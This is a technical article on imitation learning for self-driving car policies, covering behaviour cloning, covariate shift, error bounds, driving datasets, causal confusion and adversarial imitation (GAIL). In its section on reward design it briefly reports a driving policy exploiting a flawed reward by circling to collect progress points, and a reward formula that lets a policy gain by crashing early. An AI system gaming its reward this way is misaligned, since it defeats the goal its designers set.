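# Generative imitation learning for self-driving cars: training human-like policies and testing their safety

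## What imitation learning for driving is, and the two things it is judged on

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded examples of an expert performing it. In self-driving cars, the experts are usually human drivers, and the program learns to choose how the car moves. The idea dates back to at least 1989, when a neural network called ALVINN turned images of the road into steering commands. Imitation learning is now the usual way to build a car's decision-making software, and *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes its simplest form as the dominant approach.

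Anyone who builds or evaluates such software has to ask whether it drives safely and whether it drives as people do. These are separate properties, and a change that improves one can worsen the other. They are easy to confuse because most people drive safely most of the time.

### Where the policy sits

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional self-driving system as a chain of four modules. Perception turns the output of cameras and other sensors into objects and lanes. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning decides what the car itself should do, and control converts that decision into steering, throttle and braking. The *policy* is the function that does the planning, mapping what the vehicle observes to its next action or planned trajectory. In newer "end-to-end" designs, one network may cover everything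 from the sensors to the plan. Its output is still often a short trajectory for a separate controller to follow, partly because engineers can check a trajectory against obstacles and road edges before the car executes it.

*SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) uses INTERACTION, a dataset of real urban traffic, to build a case in which a car enters a roundabout. The *ego vehicle* is the car that the policy controls. Its *state* consists of its speed, its turning rate, and the relative position and velocity of the nearest vehicle in each of five sectors around it. The *action* is an acceleration. The path is fixed, so the policy decides only how fast to travel along it, including whether to wait for a gap.

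A *demonstration* is a recording of one human driver passing through the scene. The *logs* are the collection of demonstrations, here more than 750 vehicle tracks from one American roundabout. The *simulator* is a program that computes the next state from the current state and the chosen action. A *rollout* is one run in the simulator, from the moment the car appears until it leaves the scene or hits something.

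This state contains little information. It leaves out a second car hidden behind the nearest one, and anything the human driver learned from a glance or an indicator light. The policy never receives some of the information the human drivers acted on, and more training cannot recover it.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

*Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict the human's action from the state at each recorded moment. In the roundabout, a neural network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve over possible accelerations, and training adjusts the network to make the accelerations that humans chose as probable as possible. The method needs neither a simulator nor an expert available during training. Human driving logs are also plentiful, which is why Guan and colleagues consider cloning the most scalable source of supervision.

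Behavior cloning has a weakness because supervised learning expects situations at test time to resemble those in the training data, but a driving policy's own actions affect which situations it encounters. Suppose the cloned car enters a roundabout slightly late. The gap to the next vehicle is now smaller than almost any human left, so the logs contain few examples of what to do and the next action is less reliable. That action leads to a situation even less like the training data. This mismatch between the training situations and those the policy reaches through its own errors is called *covariate shift*.

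*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) describes how this failure happens on a motorway. The car drifts towards the side of the road, where humans seldom drive, and then leaves the road. In the paper's simulations, a cloned network gave the most accurate predictions for roughly the first two seconds, after which its errors accumulated. The roundabout was harder, and the cloned policy of Jamgochian and colleagues got through it without a collision in only 45.3% of runs.

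Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let e be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the expert + e × T²

The square has a simple origin. A run offers T occasions for a first error, each with probability e, and one error may carry the car into territory where it also errs at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that problems exist in which the extra cost really does grow this way. They also give a bound for a policy whose error rate is e on the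 states that it visits itself:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u × e × T

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error over the rest of the run if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the total error grows only in proportion to e × T.

At ten decisions a second, a run of 100 steps lasts ten seconds, the length Kuefler and colleagues simulated. With an error rate of 0.001, and ignoring constants, the bound for cloning allows 0.001 × 100² = 10 bad steps per run. The bound for training on the policy's own rollouts allows 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or one bad step in ten runs. For a twenty-second run, the bounds are 40 and 0.2 bad steps.

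These are worst cases. Even if the first error ruined every step after it, the average over ten seconds would be about 5 bad steps, half the bound. The comparison also slightly favours the second method, because e means different things in the two formulas, and a low error rate is harder to reach on the policy's own states than on the expert's. u is also not always small on the road. Once a car has pulled out in front of a lorry that cannot stop, no expert can rescue it, so u can approach T and the second method loses its advantage.

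Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm for reducing a policy's error in the states it reaches when it drives. The current policy drives, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and those labels are added to the training data for the next policy. Someone has to label many unusual situations by hand, which *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies as the limit on the method's scale. Much of the later work on driving is an attempt to train on rollouts without a human labeller.

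The classical analysis also counts an action as simply right or wrong, which suits a choice among a few options better than acceleration or steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow much faster than T² when actions are continuous. It constructs systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations still makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. More complex policies can avoid the problem, for example by committing to several actions at a time, and so can simple cloning if the demonstrations are varied enough. The test system was artificial and chosen for its difficulty, so the proof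 does not show that any particular car behaves this badly.

### Why imitate at all

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a *reward function* that scores each step of driving, and the policy learns by trial and error to maximise the total score. This addresses covariate shift directly, because the policy trains on the consequences of its own actions. But the reward function is hard to write, because good driving means making progress, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic law, keeping the ride comfortable and not inconveniencing other road users, and the designer has to put a number on each.

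Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested nine published reward functions by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher score. The researchers then calculated how many kilometres a car would have to drive per collision before each function rated driving above staying parked. All nine thresholds were below the estimated record of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest function would have rated driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where road-safety standards hardly apply.

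A policy can also exploit a flawed reward. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole: a vehicle drives in circles, repeatedly collecting its reward for progress without reaching its destination. Designers usually find such faults by watching the trained policy and then adjust the reward's weights, so the faults they don't see remain. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched for a comprehensive procedure to validate driving rewards and found only the eight manual checks that Knox and colleagues had suggested.

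Imitation learning replaces the written specification with examples of human driving. Nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay equal one hard brake, because the demonstrations already contain the trade-off human drivers make. The demonstrations also include the drivers' bad habits, and they contain very little information about the accidents those drivers avoided.

### What "generative" means

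Jamgochian and colleagues use the term generative imitation learning for methods that draw on both real and simulated decisions. In driving papers of that period, the term meant adversarial training, in which a classifier called the *discriminator* is trained to distinguish the policy's driving from the expert's, and its output serves as the policy's reward.

The term *generative imitation learning* has since widened to cover imitation by any model that samples behaviour from a learned distribution. Diffusion models begin with random noise and refine it step by step into a trajectory. Token models represent motion as a sequence of discrete symbols and predict each symbol from the previous ones, much as a language model does with words. Guan and colleagues trace a trend towards planners of this kind.

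Sampling is useful at the roundabout. If half of the recorded drivers accelerate to enter ahead of an approaching car and the other half wait, a model that predicts the average will creep forward into the other car's path, which none of the drivers did. A model that has learned the full distribution can sample one of the two actions instead. It can also make a bad choice, and Guan and colleagues warn that generative planners may produce trajectories that look plausible but are unsafe.

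A generative model does not by itself solve covariate shift. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a study of simulated traffic, describes this problem in models that train on logged histories and then must continue from their own earlier outputs. Adversarial training uses the policy's rollouts from the start, whereas a diffusion or token model often begins as a form of behavior cloning. The error bounds depend on the situations in which a model trains, not on its architecture.

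### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Whether a test includes the same feedback determines what it can detect. In an *open-loop* test, the policy receives a recorded situation and proposes an action or trajectory, which the tester compares with what the human did. The recording then continues unchanged, so the policy's output does not affect what it observes next. In a *closed-loop* test, the output moves the ego vehicle, and the policy must continue from where the vehicle ends up. Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, but they cannot reveal compounding errors, and they penalise sensible manoeuvres that differ from the recorded one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the usual measures of distance from the recorded path do not reliably track closed-loop performance.

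Closed-loop tests differ in how the surrounding traffic behaves. Under *log replay*, other road users repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, while *reactive agents* respond to it. The roundabout simulator uses log replay, except that during testing other cars brake if they are about to cause a collision that would not be the ego vehicle's fault.

### Safety and human-likeness

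*Safety* covers whether the car hits anything, how severe the impact is, and how close it comes to a collision when it avoids one. *Human-likeness* is how closely the car's driving resembles human driving. Researchers can compare a single trajectory with what a person did in the same situation, or compare the spread of speeds, gaps and lane changes over thousands of runs with the spread in a human population. A policy that always drives like the average motorist may stay close to each recorded path but reproduce none of the variety in human driving.

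One argument for making automated cars drive like people is safety. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues point out in *Human-Like Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Traffic Scenarios* that other drivers can predict a car more easily if it behaves as they expect from experience. They also acknowledge a debate over whether automated cars need to drive like people at all, and say that the field has no unified theory on the question.

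The argument has limits, because people also speed and tailgate. A driver ten metres behind another car at 108 km/h will reach that car's current position in a third of a second, which is less time than a person needs to react. If the logs contain such drivers, matching how often they tailgate makes a policy more human-like but also more dangerous.

Safe driving can also be unlike a human's. The parked car in the comparison by Knox and colleagues will never run into anybody. A less extreme case is a car that stops whenever it is in doubt and may pass up gaps at a roundabout that a commuter would take. Guan and colleagues note that a model that gives too much weight to avoiding imminent collisions may "freeze or crawl". Imitation can cause the same behaviour by accident. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) found that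 a cloned policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, because stationary cars in the data nearly always remain stationary at the next moment. The policy stopped too often and had difficulty setting off again.

The roundabout experiment shows the conflict. Jamgochian and colleagues compared an adversarially trained policy with their own, SHAIL, which chooses among target speeds and excludes those that would put it on course for a collision. In log replay of the recording used for training, SHAIL avoided collisions in 77.7% of runs, compared with 68.3% for the other policy. But its accelerations were far less human. On a scale where zero means that two distributions are identical, SHAIL's distance from the human drivers was 0.312, compared with 0.016 for the other policy, because SHAIL holds each acceleration constant until it reaches the target speed, which makes the ride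 jerky. After ten seconds, both policies were about equally far from where the human driver had been, at 14.9 and 14.7 metres, so measuring position alone would miss the jerkiness that a passenger would feel.

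## Choosing real and simulated driving data

A policy learns to drive from recorded demonstrations, and evaluators use the same kind of recordings to judge how human its driving is. The choice of data therefore affects both safety and human-likeness.

### The main sources

Cameras above a road can follow every vehicle that passes, but only over a short stretch. Sensors on a car can follow that car for hours, though they lose track of other road users whenever something blocks the view.

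NGSIM, which Kuefler and colleagues trained on, is a long-established public dataset of vehicle tracks taken from overhead video. It covers about 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and 500 metres of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 45 minutes of recording per road at ten frames a second. Traffic builds from free-flowing to congested, so the recordings contain many merges and tight gaps.

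They also contain well-documented tracking errors, which matter for imitation because software calculates acceleration from changes in position. At ten frames a second, misplacing a car by 10 centimetres in a single frame shifts its calculated acceleration by 20 m/s², roughly twice what hard braking can produce. Kuefler and colleagues smoothed the tracks with a Kalman filter, which blends each measured position with a prediction of where the car should be. Smoothing can also make a real emergency stop look gentler than it was.

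*The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) describes a newer alternative that used a group of drones to film traffic in Nanjing over much longer distances. The researchers had to join tracks from successive images and reconstruct those hidden under overpasses. They warn that the data do not represent night driving or bad weather.

The table compares these overhead recordings with larger collections, using figures from *UniPlanner* (2025), *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) and the dataset survey in *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026).

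| Dataset | Size | Place | Sensors | Main limitation for imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 45 minutes per road | Two Californian motorways | Overhead video | Tracking errors, short stretches |
| INTERACTION | Over 750 tracks at the roundabout described earlier | Roundabouts and junctions | Overhead video | Each track covers one brief passage |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 103,354 scenes, over 570 hours | Six US cities | Sensors on Waymo's cars | No full camera images |
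| nuPlan | 1,200 hours | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | Several sensors on a car | Mostly routine driving |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV | 1,727 hours | 25 countries | Seven cameras | Clips last 20 seconds |
| NATIX | About 5,500 hours | 28 countries | Several cameras | Public release still in stages |
| CROWD | 36,204 hours | 238 countries and territories | Dashcams | No steering or speed records |

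CROWD is by far the largest of these, but consists of references to YouTube videos with automatic object labels, so a developer would have to infer each driver's actions from the video. Private logs are larger still. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving from Waymo's fleet, over 370 times as much as nuPlan.

### What is missing from the logs

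Near-crashes are so rare that a large dataset can contain only a handful. The best American count comes from SHRP 2, a study that recorded more than 3,500 volunteers in their own cars. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that a dozen search algorithms, followed by manual checks, found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5,512,900 trip files. TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives the distance as about 35 million miles, or one near-crash per 13,000 miles. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) lists about 7,000 verified near-crashes in 34.5 million miles, or one per 4,900. Both counts come from the same study, so the measured rate depends heavily on how people search for near-crashes.

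If the nuPlan cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they covered about 24,000 miles. At the SHRP 2 rates, ordinary drivers would have had between two and five near-crashes in that distance.

Waymo has published a count for a broader category of unusual scenes, including roadworks, animals on the road and vehicles cutting in. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of logs and found that 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, met their criteria. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Many of these scenes are unusual but not dangerous, so near-crashes are rarer still. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) argue that this scarcity makes it hard to learn human-like collision avoidance from data alone.

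Driving logs rarely show how to recover from the positions that covariate shift leads a policy into, because competent drivers correct a drift while it is still small.

Driving logs don't record the driver's intention. A driver who slows down after noticing a child on the pavement and one who is looking for a parking space can produce the same recorded deceleration. Developers usually reconstruct the goal from what happened next. Xu and colleagues, for example, label each moment "left", "right" or "straight" according to the route over the following ten seconds. A policy can learn from these labels which road to take, but not why the driver braked. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) lists a new dataset, KITScenes LongTail, that adds reasoning traces to its logs, though reasons supplied after the event are also reconstructions.

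Collections of near-accidents can supply some of the missing events. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) draws on a Tokyo archive of more than 220,000 dashcam clips, though copyright limited the study to 1,000 of them. Each clip covers the ten seconds before a critical moment and the five seconds after it. Such archives also overrepresent danger, so a policy trained mainly on them may brake for threats that almost never materialise.

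### Filling the gaps with simulation

When driving data lacks examples of recovery, the standard remedy is to move the recorded car off its path and teach the policy how to get back. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used this method at Waymo in *ChauffeurNet* after finding that cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million recorded examples. They also added training penalties for undesirable events, and the resulting policy drove a real car. But no human drove the return paths, so the designer has to guess how sharply the car should steer back.

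ChauffeurNet worked with a simplified view of the scene from above. A policy that takes camera images also needs images of the road from the displaced position, which neural rendering can supply. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds recorded scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that software can draw from a new viewpoint. Its simulator moves the ego vehicle up to 20 metres along the road or 2 metres sideways from its recorded position. This produces lane drifts, near-collisions and conflicts with vehicles cutting in. The surrounding cars are reactive agents, and the researchers discard any displacement that ends in a collision or off the road.

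Each new situation also needs a correct trajectory for the policy to learn. Tian and colleagues compared two substitutes for the human expert. The recovery expert searches a library of human trajectories for one that leads back towards the recorded path. The planner expert is a rule-based program that uses the exact position of every road user to calculate a good trajectory. Training on the planner's trajectories generally produced better policies and kept helping as the amount of simulated data grew. The recovery expert's benefits levelled off sooner because its trajectories always lead back to the same recorded paths. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's better results sometimes come with less human-like driving.

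Their results on a benchmark of difficult scenes show how large that exchange can be. Adding simulated data raised a diffusion planner's overall score from 27.5 to 32.6 out of 100. In the benchmark's synthetic scenes, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 80.1 to 86.4, while one of its two comfort scores fell from 72.8 to 31.9. The synthetic scenes use the same rendering method as the training data, which may have inflated the result. On the benchmark's real scenes, the planner's combined score rose by only 0.8 points.

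A policy trained on rendered images can learn to respond to visual faults such as flicker or false shadows. Tian and colleagues removed poorly reconstructed scenes and mixed real images into the training data, but still found that accumulating artefacts could make some policies worse.

Another weakness of synthetic dangerous scenes is how the other vehicles behave. In SimScale, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Real drivers also panic, swerve or fail to notice hazards, and a policy may come to rely on simulated vehicles that always brake sensibly. Still, policies trained on 120,000 scenes with reactive traffic scored higher than those trained on 141,000 scenes in which the other vehicles followed fixed recordings.

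An expert that knows more than the policy can observe can teach it false associations. Codevilla and colleagues took their demonstrations from a simulated driver with access to information that the policy's camera could not provide. If such an expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the image shows no reason to brake. The policy may link the braking to the van, or to anything else in the image.

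### Learning from the wrong cue

A policy suffers from *causal confusion* when it predicts the expert's actions from something that accompanies them but does not cause them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the classic example of a camera view that includes the brake indicator on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver is braking, so it predicts braking at the next moment very well. A policy can learn to use the light as its cue to brake, and would then fail to start braking when the light is off or to stop braking once it is on.

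Giving the policy its previous action as an input creates the same problem. Drivers seldom change their acceleration much within a tenth of a second, so repeating the last action produces a small prediction error. Open-loop tests don't reveal the problem because the input is always the human's last action, whereas in a closed loop the policy receives its own last action and repeats its mistakes.

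Kuefler and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2017 highway study. Their policies relied too much on the previous action and too little on the other inputs. Replacing the previous action with random noise early in training did not solve the problem. Policies still drove worse when given the previous action, so the researchers removed it from the inputs.

Later work suggests that removing one input may not be enough. Codevilla and colleagues traced their stopping problem to the car's current speed, which the policy needs for other purposes. They reduced the policy's dependence on this input by also training the network to estimate speed from the camera image, which forced it to use visual cues such as free space ahead. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, withheld the last velocity command and found that the policy used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead. *Data Scaling Laws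 for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) left out the car's past path to avoid such a shortcut but kept its current speed and acceleration, which may still allow part of it.

The shortcut can also make a benchmark misleading. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, a popular dataset, a policy can score well by extending the car's past motion, without using any camera images. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) tests for the shortcut by giving a policy the same recorded history with different destinations. A policy that only extends its past motion will drive the same way whatever the destination. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation made policies adapt better in this test.

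Other remedies work on the training data. According to *Aero-VPA*, ChauffeurNet hid the past motion in some training examples, and later researchers gave more weight to the moments when the expert's action changes. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze to guide the policy towards the relevant parts of the scene.

### Whose driving the policy copies

Overhead recordings include every driver who happened to pass, so a "human-like" policy is one that drives like the local population. A policy that copied those drivers perfectly would crash about as often as they do.

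A developer can choose better drivers instead. Baniodeh and colleagues trained only on demonstrations by Waymo's safety drivers, the professionals who supervise its test cars, and excluded all the miles the software drove. This should remove some bad habits, but it also changes the standard for human-like driving. A policy that closely matches professional drivers may look less human beside ordinary motorists because it leaves larger gaps.

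Such logs still include ordinary drivers in the surrounding traffic. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on these other road users and then tested them on the recorded Waymo car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so the ratio could differ for footage from other sources.

Some logs record automated driving instead of human driving. *UniPlanner* combines nuPlan's human driving with a Lyft dataset of more than 1,000 hours from a fleet of 20 self-driving vehicles. The Waymo collection of rare scenes also mixes manual and automated driving. Copying an automated fleet can give a policy a cautious style with little effort, but it also transfers the old software's faults, and similarity to those logs isn't evidence that the policy drives like a human. *PAVE* (2025) labels every frame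 of its more than 140 hours as human or automated, so developers can separate the two.

Policies can also be judged against expert ratings. For part of the Waymo collection, trained raters gave each of three possible trajectories at a critical moment a score from 0 to 10. A policy can then score well for a sensible manoeuvre that the recorded driver did not choose. The ratings reflect what people think a good driver should do, which may differ from what drivers actually do.

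### How much more data helps

More data reliably improves predictions of what a human driver will do next. The effect on closed-loop driving is less consistent.

Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a camera-based policy, which predicts a single trajectory, on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error in its predicted position three seconds ahead from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or 2.6%. They estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000, though their formulas tended to be optimistic. A larger image network reached the 8,192-hour accuracy with only about 3,000 hours. In closed-loop simulation on quiet highways, however, the distance driven before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre.

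In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked with the carmaker Li Auto and used up to 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. Their fitted curve implies that each doubling of the data cuts open-loop error by about 12%. In closed-loop tests, safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Choosing the right data helped more. When the researchers doubled the examples of two difficult manoeuvres without enlarging the dataset, open-loop performance on them improved by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling the examples improved it by 22.8% to 32.9%.

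Baniodeh and colleagues found that closed-loop driving kept improving as they increased data, model size and computing power together. Their results imply that ten times the computing power calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many training examples. They counted a simulated run as a failure if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the drop in failures does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

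The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. Baniodeh and colleagues used a generative model that samples many possible futures. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that predicts one trajectory improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while a diffusion planner kept improving up to the largest dataset tested. Tian and colleagues saw a similar split with simulated data. Their single-trajectory planner began to get worse once there were as many simulated scenes as real ones, which they attribute to it averaging several valid answers. These studies used different sensors, simulators and scores, so they support choosing a generative model for large, varied datasets but don't show how many hours of data it will need.

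### Checks before training

- Recalculate speed and acceleration from the recorded positions. Look for values that no car could reach and for vehicles that overlap.
- Feed the recorded actions into the simulator and see whether the car ends up where it really went. If it does not, the policy will learn actions that have different effects in simulation.
- Count turns, lane changes, hard braking and short times to collision separately. In the NVIDIA data, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, so a good average can conceal poor turning.
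- Identify who or what was driving in every segment, and decide whether that driver is the intended standard for human-likeness.
- Separate training and test data by place or by trip. Baniodeh and colleagues cut 16-second examples at 1.5-second intervals, so neighbouring examples share about 90% of their content. A random split would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set.
- Train a small model that sees only the car's own past motion. If it scores almost as well as the full policy, the test cannot show whether the policy is paying attention to the road.
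- Train once with the simulated data and once without, then compare collisions, comfort and human-likeness separately on real scenes.
- Confirm that the data are still available. In March 2026, Alam and colleagues could verify public access to only 23 of the 26 datasets they checked.

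## Training a policy against a discriminator

Behaviour cloning never trains a policy on the situations its own mistakes lead to, and DAgger does so only if an expert is available to label them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces that expert with a discriminator, whose score for the policy's simulated driving serves as the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method and tested it on simulated control tasks such as robot walking, and driving researchers adopted it within a year.

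### The training loop

The discriminator D takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. Roll out the current policy from recorded starting scenes and store every state and action.
2. Train D on these pairs together with pairs from the logs, so that its output rises for the expert's driving and falls for the policy's.
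3. Give each step of the policy's driving a reward of −log(1 − D), using the natural logarithm.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so that it collects more reward over the whole run, then return to step 1.

The reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. Suppose the policy enters the roundabout late and ends up unusually close to the car ahead. The logs contain few such gaps, so D falls to 0.1. If the policy drops back to an ordinary gap, D rises to 0.5 and the reward per step rises from 0.11 to 0.69. The policy learns by trial and error which actions lead back to higher rewards, so nobody has to demonstrate the recovery.

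The policy update uses sampled runs to estimate which actions helped, so the estimate is noisy. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy and therefore how much damage a bad estimate can do.

Papers disagree about which way D points. In Ho and Ermon's own formulas, D is high for the policy's driving and the policy tries to lower it, the reverse of the convention here. They also turn D into a reward in different ways:

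| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, but their signs differ, which matters if a crash ends the run. The first formula gives a positive reward at every step, so a policy that crashes loses the reward from the remaining steps. In a 100-step run worth 0.69 per step, a policy that crashes at step 40 loses about 41 points before discounting, although the formula contains no term for collisions. The second formula gives a negative reward at every step, so a policy can improve its total by crashing early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) identified this kind of reward bias as a problem in adversarial imitation. Some of the caution that a GAIL policy learns may therefore come from the choice of formula rather than from the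 human drivers.

### Why matching visits limits compounding error

GAIL tries to match the expert's *occupancy measure*, which records how often a driver visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × [P(s at step 0) + γ P(s at step 1) + γ² P(s at step 2) + …]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the driver chooses action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The best possible discriminator's output, D, is the expert's occupancy divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's. A value of 0.1 means that the policy visits a state-action pair nine times as often as the expert, and 0.9 means the reverse. The reward therefore steers the policy away from pairs it visits too often and towards those it visits too rarely. If the two occupancy measures match everywhere, D is 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than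 chance.

Behavioural cloning compares the policy's actions with the expert's only in states that the expert visited. GAIL also compares the states that the policy reaches with the expert's, so a drift towards the kerb lowers the reward at every step until the car returns to where the expert would drive.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proved that GAIL's worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the run, while cloning's grows with the square of the length. The paper measures length by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count towards the total. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps.

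As with the bounds for DAgger, the two results start from different kinds of error, and Xu, Li and Yu explicitly decline to conclude that GAIL is better overall. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) adds that their analysis of GAIL assumes known dynamics, and that GAIL's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, whereas cloning's is inversely proportional to the number itself. A hundred times more demonstrations would cut GAIL's error tenfold and cloning's a hundredfold.

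Researchers also disagree about whether cloning has to compound its errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) finds that a long horizon need not hurt cloning if training maximises the probability of the expert's actions and certain conditions hold. Simchowitz and colleagues reply that those conditions cannot be met by a deterministic expert with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Their own negative result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the expert's behaviour, if it uses demonstrations alone. The result does not cover GAIL because GAIL drives in a simulator, and a discriminator without that simulator would not be enough to exempt it.

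Matching the logs exactly isn't a sensible goal when data is limited. Ho and Ermon point out that most possible state-action pairs never appear in the logs, so a policy that matched the logs exactly could never visit those pairs. A neural discriminator avoids this problem by giving similar scores to similar situations. A smaller network generalises better from few demonstrations but misses finer differences between the policy and the expert.

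GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of simulation. On the hardest of nine control tasks, which used a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon's GAIL policy matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But GAIL used about as much simulated experience as training the expert from a known reward. Cloning learned more efficiently on one task, a simple reaching arm. Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy to save simulation time.

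### A first test on the highway

The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* credits Kuefler and colleagues with the first use of GAIL for highway driving. They trained a policy on the NGSIM recordings with the −log(1 − D) reward. The policy took 51 numbers as input: 8 describing the car and its lane, 40 from simulated laser beams that measured the distance and relative speed of surrounding objects, and 3 flags for colliding, leaving the road and reversing. It output an acceleration and a turn rate ten times a second.

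The researchers simulated each of 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times per model, because the policies choose their actions at random from a learned distribution. GAIL predicted the recorded car's path better than cloning after about two seconds, when cloning's errors began to accumulate. The GAIL policies also collided and left the road less often than every other learned model. A GAIL policy with memory of earlier observations came closest to the human rate of lane changes.

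The policy's steering was less human-like. On a straight road, it alternated between small left and right turns, where a human would hold the wheel nearly still. The discriminator probably had little evidence of this alternation because it scored one state and action at a time, its inputs left out the previous action, and each small turn looks normal by itself. The policy also braked hard less often than the human drivers, which may be good for passengers but is not an accurate imitation.

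The collision rates are useful for ranking the models but not for estimating risk. The simulator used log replay, except that other cars braked if they were about to rear-end the ego vehicle. A rule-based controller crashed about as often as the GAIL policy with memory, although it should not have collided at all. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the replayed cars caused these crashes because they could not respond fully when the ego vehicle left its recorded position.

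### When every car runs the policy

A policy that drives one car well while the others replay recorded trajectories may fail when it drives every car. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) wanted to fill a simulated highway with human-like cars, and found that policies trained on a single vehicle got worse quickly as they controlled more of the cars.

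The cause is another form of covariate shift. During training, the cars around the policy follow paths that real people drove, but afterwards they are driven by copies of the policy, each of which makes small errors. If one car brakes slightly late, the car behind it has to respond to a gap that did not occur in training, and that response disturbs the next car back. Errors therefore spread from car to car as well as over time.

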